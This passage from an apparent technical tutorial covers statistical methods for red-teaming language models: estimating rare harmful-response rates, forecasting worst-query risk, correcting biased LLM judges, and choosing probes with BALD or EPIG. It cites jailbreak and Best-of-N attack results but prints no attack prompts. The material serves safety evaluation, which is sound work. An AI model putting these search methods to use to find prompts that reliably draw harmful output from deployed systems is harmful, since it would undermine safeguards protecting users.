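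All these methods assume that the surrogate can predict an input's result from the results of nearby inputs. Bect and colleagues say that a suitable Gaussian process is easy to choose when there are few input variables and the function tends to be smooth, but that difficulties arise when there are many. Prompts are a hard case because rewording one can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A surrogate that predicted similar chances for these two wordings because it treated them as nearby inputs would have been wrong by a factor of about 200,000.

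### Reaching severe failures through milder ones

Subset simulation splits a small probability into larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce a mildly bad response, 10% of those produce a worse one, and 10% of those produce a severe one, the severe failure has a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The tester keeps the prompts with the worst responses, changes them slightly to find new prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and then raises the threshold. At each stage, the tester estimates a probability of around 10%, which doesn't take many queries.

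*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It required as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. The failures were extremely long responses and, for the ten open-weight models, endless repetition. A program can score both on a continuous scale.

Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, made by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users would see these failures. A red team would also need a harm score that rises gradually as responses approach a severe failure. If a model either refuses completely or complies completely, there are no milder failures to guide the search toward severe ones.

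### Forecasting the worst prompt

A team can also use near misses to predict failures it has not seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest values in a small evaluation to extrapolate to the highest value among many more prompts, which they call the *worst-query risk*.

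The extrapolation uses a transformed score, with natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer scores.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

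| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

A team that sent 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures, but it could still predict that a million prompts would include one that produces a failure about 6.5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging many responses. With evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method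 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-fitting method.

The researchers also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better attack prompts than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers assumed it cost 10 to 100 times as much. The red team tried 100 to 1,000 prompts from each generator, fitted a line to each set of results, and predicted which generator would find the more effective attack prompt for the same money. In one case, the risk from Sonnet's prompts was higher and rose faster as more were tried, but the forecast correctly favoured using ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

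Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time. The overall improvement was modest, but the forecasts were most accurate where a wrong choice would have mattered most.

### When failures are isolated

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two assumptions behind the straight line. The first is that the highest scores stay on the line at rarities far beyond those in the evaluation, and the second is that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a separate, dangerous kind, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes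 only the ordinary prompts and can badly underestimate the risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using user prompts from real conversations that were marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. By contrast, the standard way of fitting the line usually gives forecasts that are too high when the tail is perfectly straight.

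They argue that a better forecaster may not help, because scores on common prompts may carry little information about scores on rare ones. They instead train the model until its worst failures become predictable, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main tests. A developer could do this before release, but a red team has to test the model as it is.

The choice of acquisition rule also matters much less when failures are isolated. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts fail because of something the surrogate's features don't capture. Any rule whose choices are unrelated to those failures has about a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 queries, so BALD and a targeted rule would both do only as well as random choice.

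Random probes still let a team put a limit on the failure rate when every verdict is harmless. After 3,000 harmless verdicts on random prompts from the target distribution, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, whatever pattern the failures follow. After 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. Harmless verdicts on prompts selected by BALD or SUR give no such guarantee, because any limit based on them depends on the surrogate. A team that has to report on rare failures should therefore reserve enough of its budget for random probes to show the limit it needs.

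## When is learning about nuisance factors worth the queries?

Learning about a nuisance factor is worth the queries when the factor affects the verdicts the team relies on for its main question. A judge's bias, for example, shifts every score. If the team is wrong about the bias, more probes can make its estimate of harm worse, and it may need to spend queries that reveal nothing new about the tested model to fix this. By contrast, the averages of the 100 irrelevant clusters in the earlier example had no effect on the medical scores.

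### A judge that scores too high

Suppose a red team wants to know how harmful a model's responses are to one kind of request. The judge gives each response a number:

score = harm tendency + judge bias + noise

The true harm tendency is 0 and the true bias is 1, so the scores average 1. The team's prior for the harm tendency has mean 0 and variance 1. The team trusts the judge, so its prior for the bias has mean 0 and variance only 0.01.

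Even with unlimited ordinary probes, the team learns only the sum of harm and bias, which is 1. Bayes' rule divides that sum in proportion to the prior variances, so the estimate of harm is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Its standard deviation is 0.10, which puts the estimate about ten standard deviations from the truth, and the team would have been better off with its prior.

The team can also have the judge score *reference items*, which are responses whose harm trusted people have already established. Subtracting the known harm from the judge's score leaves only bias and noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 and the team adds n reference items to its unlimited probes, then on average

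estimated harm = 100/(101 + 4n)

standard deviation = 1/√(101 + 4n)

| Reference items | Estimated harm | Standard deviation | Information about the true harm (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | −68 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −32 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.045 | −9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 4.2 |

The last column compares the probability density the team gives to the true value, 0, before and after the data. Each bit is a factor of two, and a negative number means the data moved the team away from the truth. The team needs about 320 reference items to get back to zero bits.

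Progress is slow because the team's trust in the judge has the same effect as 25 reference items that showed no bias. If the team had given the bias a variance of 1, ten reference items would have brought the estimate to about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Allowing for more uncertainty about the judge therefore helps more than many extra queries.

### Negative interference

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) call this problem *negative interference* in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. It occurs when wrong beliefs about nuisance parameters cause new data, on average, to lower the probability the learner gives to the target's true value. This can't happen on average if the model is correct and has no nuisance parameters.

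The effect can start with the first query. If ordinary probes also have a noise variance of 0.25, the team expects its first one to give 1.14 bits about harm. In fact, the probe gives −1.61 bits on average. Sloman and colleagues show that the true figure is a difference between two errors:

information gained = error of the overall prediction − error of the prediction for someone who knows the true target

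Each error measures how far the predicted distribution of scores is from the real one. The team's overall prediction is vague, so its error is only 1.16 bits. Someone who knew the harm was 0 but shared the team's trust in the judge would confidently expect scores near 0 and have an error of 2.77 bits. If the team had given the bias a variance of 1, the same probe would have been worth about 0.10 bits.

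Sloman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the information can be arbitrarily negative. In this example, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 10 would make the first probe lose about 220 bits. Many real judges score on a fixed scale, which limits how large their bias can be.

Sloman and colleagues also prove that, when negative interference is present, moving the learner's beliefs about the nuisance parameters towards the truth lowers a bound on the error that causes the interference. They therefore treat learning about nuisance parameters as a second goal, and use the earlier chain rule to split the BALD score between the two goals. The learner faces a dilemma because a query that is good for one goal is often poor for the other. They illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. A query that sets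 one input to a huge value and the other to zero gives a lot of information about the first input's coefficient and none about the second's.

To see how often queries mislead, they drew 10,000 sets of true parameter values in each of three simulated settings:

| Setting | Target | Nuisance parameters | Share with negative interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One coefficient | Three other coefficients | 42% |
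| Preference model | A user's underlying preference | How accurately the user takes in the options | 25% |
| Gaussian process | One lengthscale | Another lengthscale and the function itself | 58% |

All three settings are synthetic, and Sloman and colleagues warn that the Gaussian-process figure probably has larger simulation errors. In the linear and preference models, they used the query that would be best if only the target mattered.

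The true values were drawn from the learner's own prior, so the learner's beliefs were right on average. Misleading queries can therefore be common even when the prior is reasonable. The percentages count how often queries mislead, not how badly. Averaged over all the draws, the information gained equals what the learner expected, which is never negative, so the gains at least offset the losses. A red team with a mistaken prior, like the one that trusted its judge, has no such guarantee.

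### Would BALD have caught the bias?

In this example, BALD protects the team from a biased judge no better than a rule that targets harm alone, even though BALD gives credit for nuisance information. If ordinary probes and reference items use the same amount of the budget, the two rules choose the same queries. Both send 25 ordinary probes before the first reference item, then divide the remaining queries about equally between the two types.

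The delay comes from the team's prior. At the start, a reference item scores only 0.03 bits under BALD, because the team thinks it already knows the bias. A more confident team, with a variance of 0.0001 for the bias, would send 2,500 ordinary probes first, while a team with a variance of 1 would alternate almost from the start. BALD favors queries that reduce the surrogate's uncertainty, so it can't correct a wrong estimate to which the surrogate assigns low variance.

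The example also shows that a targeted rule can still spend queries on nuisance factors. Once the team knows the sum of harm and bias fairly well, learning the bias is the best way to learn the harm, so the targeted rule switches to reference items. A rule that plans ahead can switch sooner. In the drug simulation described earlier, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu trained a network on whole experiments and scored it only on information about absorption. It still learned to resume dosing earlier in patients who cleared the drug quickly.

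The dilemma is therefore partly a problem for rules that look only one query ahead. But the simulated patients came from the same range the network was trained on. Planning doesn't help if the planner assigns almost no probability to the true nuisance value.

### How biased are real judges?

Language-model judges can have a strong bias in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports a check of its judge on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe (a false-alarm rate of 13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe (a miss rate of 1.6%).

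A team that knows these rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, which for a failure rate becomes

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If the *SARSteer* judge flagged 20% of a model's responses, the corrected failure rate would be about 7.4%. If it flagged 13.7%, there might be no failures.

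The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled responses, which limits the precision of the result. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, the team needs about 200 human-labelled ones to get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. Adding ordinary probes would not help, just as it didn't in the example with the biased judge.

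Lee, Zeng and colleagues also recommend a small pilot, such as ten items of each type, to find which kind of error adds more uncertainty. When failures are rare, it is usually false alarms. With the *SARSteer* error rates and a true failure rate of 7.4%, their variance formula gives a ratio of about 34 harmless reference items to every harmful one, so a team that tested its judge mostly on harmful examples would be misallocating its budget.

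Teams may tend to buy too few trusted labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between cheap judge scores and expensive trusted labels. At the best split, the share of uncertainty that comes from calibrating the judge equals the share of the budget spent on trusted labels. In an evaluation with 1,000 prompts and 50 trusted labels, calibration caused about 90% of the uncertainty. The most precise split would have used trusted labels for about 17% of the prompts instead of 5%. The cheaper design still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using trusted labels throughout. A team that only needs to know which of two models is safer may therefore need fewer trusted labels than one that has to report a failure rate.

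Even comparisons can go wrong if the judge treats the models differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

Reference items have this problem too, because the correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on them as on the team's own responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, and on average was only slightly better than chance.

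That result makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary responses, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, about 22% of which actually were. But a red team would report these flagged responses as failures, so the errors still matter. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. In some categories they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so adding more judges would not have solved the problem.

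Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from false alarms. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about ten of 10,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack before correcting for false alarms but was the weakest afterwards.

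Reference items should therefore come from the same kinds of attack and the same model as the probes, which makes them harder to collect. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate judges, similarly warns that calibration may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

### When the surrogate has the wrong shape

The team that trusted its judge had a parameter for bias in its surrogate, so enough reference items could correct the mistake. But a surrogate can also have an error that none of its parameters can represent. BALD can then choose the queries that are worst at revealing that error.

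Suppose harm depends on how explicitly a request states its purpose, on a scale x from 0 to 4. Vague requests get useless answers and blatant ones get refusals, so harm is highest in the middle:

average harm = 1 + 2x − 0.5x²

The average is 1 at both ends of the scale and 3 at the midpoint. If the surrogate is a straight line, BALD puts all its probes at the two ends, because these reveal most about the line's slope and height. The surrogate then predicts an average of 1 everywhere, with increasing confidence. If requests are spread evenly over the scale, its mean squared error is 2.13, compared with 0.36 for a line fitted to evenly spread probes.

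In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) used the same curve in an experiment with a straight-line model. They compared random choice, an information-only rule equivalent to BALD, and two new rules. One new rule, R-I, multiplies the information score by a factor that favours queries that make the whole set more representative of the target distribution. R-I beat both random choice and the information-only rule.

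Their other rule, R-IDeA, also favours inputs where the model disagrees with a second model that fits the same data but has been trained to differ. The aim is to find queries whose effect on the model will offset the model's built-in error. R-IDeA did best on the curve and on two other simulated tasks, locating sound sources and measuring how a drug moves through the body. In those two tasks, it also chose the least representative queries, so representativeness isn't all that matters when a model is wrong. The tester must choose settings for both rules, and Tang and colleagues say finding good settings automatically is still an open problem.

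Another approach is to trust the model less. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard information score uses the model twice, to predict a query's results and to interpret them. They instead choose the experiment that gives the most information in the worst case, when an opponent can change the process that produces the data within a fixed limit. The matching belief update raises the likelihood (the probability of the data under each parameter setting) to a power α between 0 and 1, which weakens the effect of the data.

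With the biased judge, this would help only if the team chose a very small α. If the team treats all the ordinary probes as one experiment about harm, an α of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the variance of the bias to 0.02, which moves the estimate from 0.99 to 0.98. To bring the estimate down to 0.5, the team would need an α of 0.01. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe α as a modelling choice that the experimenter makes before seeing the data, so a team that wrongly trusts its judge would probably choose an α close to 1.

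More cautious updating can still be worthwhile, because it may reduce performance only slightly when the model is correct. In experiments, a related method from *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) performed about as well as standard design when the model was correct and tended to do better when it wasn't.

### When the team is unsure of its target

Nuisance information is also more useful when the team does not know exactly what it is looking for. EPIG needs a sample of target inputs, which a team may not have before launch.

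Bickford Smith and colleagues tested how much EPIG depends on this sample, using the three MNIST pools described earlier. In one version, EPIG knew only how common each digit was in the test set. It built a target sample by giving each pool image a weight:

weight = sum over labels of (target share of the label × predicted probability of the label) / average predicted probability of the label in the pool

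In the unbalanced pool, digits 0 to 4 each make up 1/55 of the images but a tenth of the test set. An image that the model confidently recognizes as a 3 therefore gets a weight of about 5.5, while an 8 gets about 0.55. In another version, EPIG had no information about the target and used the pool instead. EPIG still performed strongly in both versions on all three pools.

A red team could do something similar with topics. If 20% of conversations are about medicine, but only 2% of the prompts in the pool are, each medical prompt in the target sample would get a weight of 10. The team would need only overall usage statistics, not the conversations themselves.

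Using the pool as the target is riskier than the MNIST results suggest. All the irrelevant digits in that test shared one label, so the model may not have had much to learn about them. With the 101 clusters, EPIG would score each untested irrelevant cluster almost six times as high as the medical cluster, so it would query all 100 of them first, as BALD did.

A target that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. EPIG gives a score of zero to any probe whose verdict is unrelated to the verdicts on target inputs, however uncertain the surrogate is about that probe. Suppose the team decides that only medical prompts matter, and attackers then start using one of the 100 clusters, such as requests in invented languages. EPIG would never test that cluster, while BALD would reach it within its first 100 queries. A target sample built from last month's conversations has the same weakness, because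 it leaves out whatever users and attackers have not yet tried.

The team can protect itself by giving a little weight to everything else. Suppose 95% of the target distribution is medical and the other 5% is spread evenly over the 100 remaining clusters. EPIG then sends 32 medical prompts, tries each of the other clusters once, and returns to medicine. After 132 queries, the results are as follows:

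| Rule | Medical queries | Variance left for the medical cluster | Other clusters tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIG, medical target only | 132 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| EPIG, 5% of the target spread over other clusters | 32 | 0.030 | 100 |
| BALD | 1 | 0.50 | 100 |

The mixed target gives the same coverage as BALD and a far better estimate for the medical cluster. It still can't find failures on prompts outside the pool, and one probe per cluster will miss a failure that occurs on only a few of the cluster's prompts.

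### The cost of computing EPIG

For yes-or-no verdicts, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with every target input, but for single queries the difference may not matter to a red team.

With 100 sample models, 100,000 candidate prompts and 1,000 target prompts, BALD needs 10 million predictions. EPIG needs 10.1 million predictions and then about 10 billion multiplications to combine them. A graphics card can do these multiplications in seconds. The predictions usually take longer, but EPIG needs only 1% more of them. If a red team waits seconds for each response and pays for each verdict, saving even a few queries would make up for EPIG's extra computation.

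The difference is much larger when the team chooses prompts in batches. Ten yes-or-no verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, so BatchBALD needs 1,024 joint probabilities for a batch of ten. EPIG needs 2,048 for each target, or about 2 million for 1,000 targets. Kirsch and colleagues point out that even BatchBALD becomes impractical for large batches.

BatchBALD also has a guarantee that EPIG lacks. If the team builds a batch by adding the best prompt at each step, the batch has at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch. Kirsch and colleagues did not find that EPIG did worse in practice without this guarantee. For numerical scores, BALD needs a more complicated calculation too, so BALD and EPIG usually take about the same amount of computation for single queries.

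### Mixing the rules

Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between queries for the target and queries for the nuisance parameters, ideally switching more often when the risk of negative interference is high. They also mention choosing the goal at random at each step. They did not test either policy.

The biased judge gives an idea of what alternation could achieve. Suppose the team has 50 queries and starts with its original trust in the judge:

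| Policy | Ordinary probes | Reference items | Estimated harm (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probes only | 50 | 0 | 0.99 |
| BALD or the targeted rule | 37 | 13 | 0.65 |
| Strict alternation | 25 | 25 | 0.49 |
| Strict alternation, bias variance raised to 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.01 |

Alternating works better than either rule alone because it doesn't depend on the team's confidence in the judge. If that confidence had been justified and the judge were unbiased, alternating would have given only a slightly higher standard deviation after 50 queries, 0.122 compared with 0.115 for the targeted rule. But the largest improvement again comes from changing the prior.

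A fixed alternation wastes queries when the nuisance factors have no effect on the target. With the 101 clusters, it would use half of the budget on irrelevant prompts. The HIPE rule avoids this by giving nuisance settings weight only if knowing them would improve predictions. But these weights come from the surrogate, so if the surrogate underestimates the uncertainty about a setting, that setting will get too little weight.

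Surprising verdicts on random probes can show that the surrogate is wrong or the target too narrow. If the team draws 100 of its 1,000 queries at random from a broad pool, there is an 87% chance that they include at least one prompt from a topic that makes up 2% of the pool. Random probes can't reveal a biased judge, because the same judge scores them, so a team needs both random probes and reference items.

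The general knowledge gained with BALD could also be useful later if the team plans to use one surrogate for many questions. Its usefulness depends on whether the team can still query the model when a new question comes up. In the example with 101 clusters, trying each irrelevant cluster once saves one query for every cluster that later turns out to matter. If ten of them do, the team has used 100 queries to save ten. Waiting for the new question is better unless the team will soon lose access to the model, for instance at the end of a short testing period before release.

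Reference items are more worthwhile, because every later question about the same model depends on the same judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that a team can calibrate a judge once and use it to evaluate several systems on the same prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests caution, because a judge's errors can change with the model. The team should therefore check a few new reference items for each new model.

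Reusing the surrogate itself on a new version of the tested model carries a similar risk. Sloman and colleagues point out that when a learner transfers knowledge between tasks, whatever is specific to the old task acts as a nuisance parameter. If the surrogate generalized from an unusual weakness in the old version, its predictions for the new version could be worse than those of a surrogate with no data.
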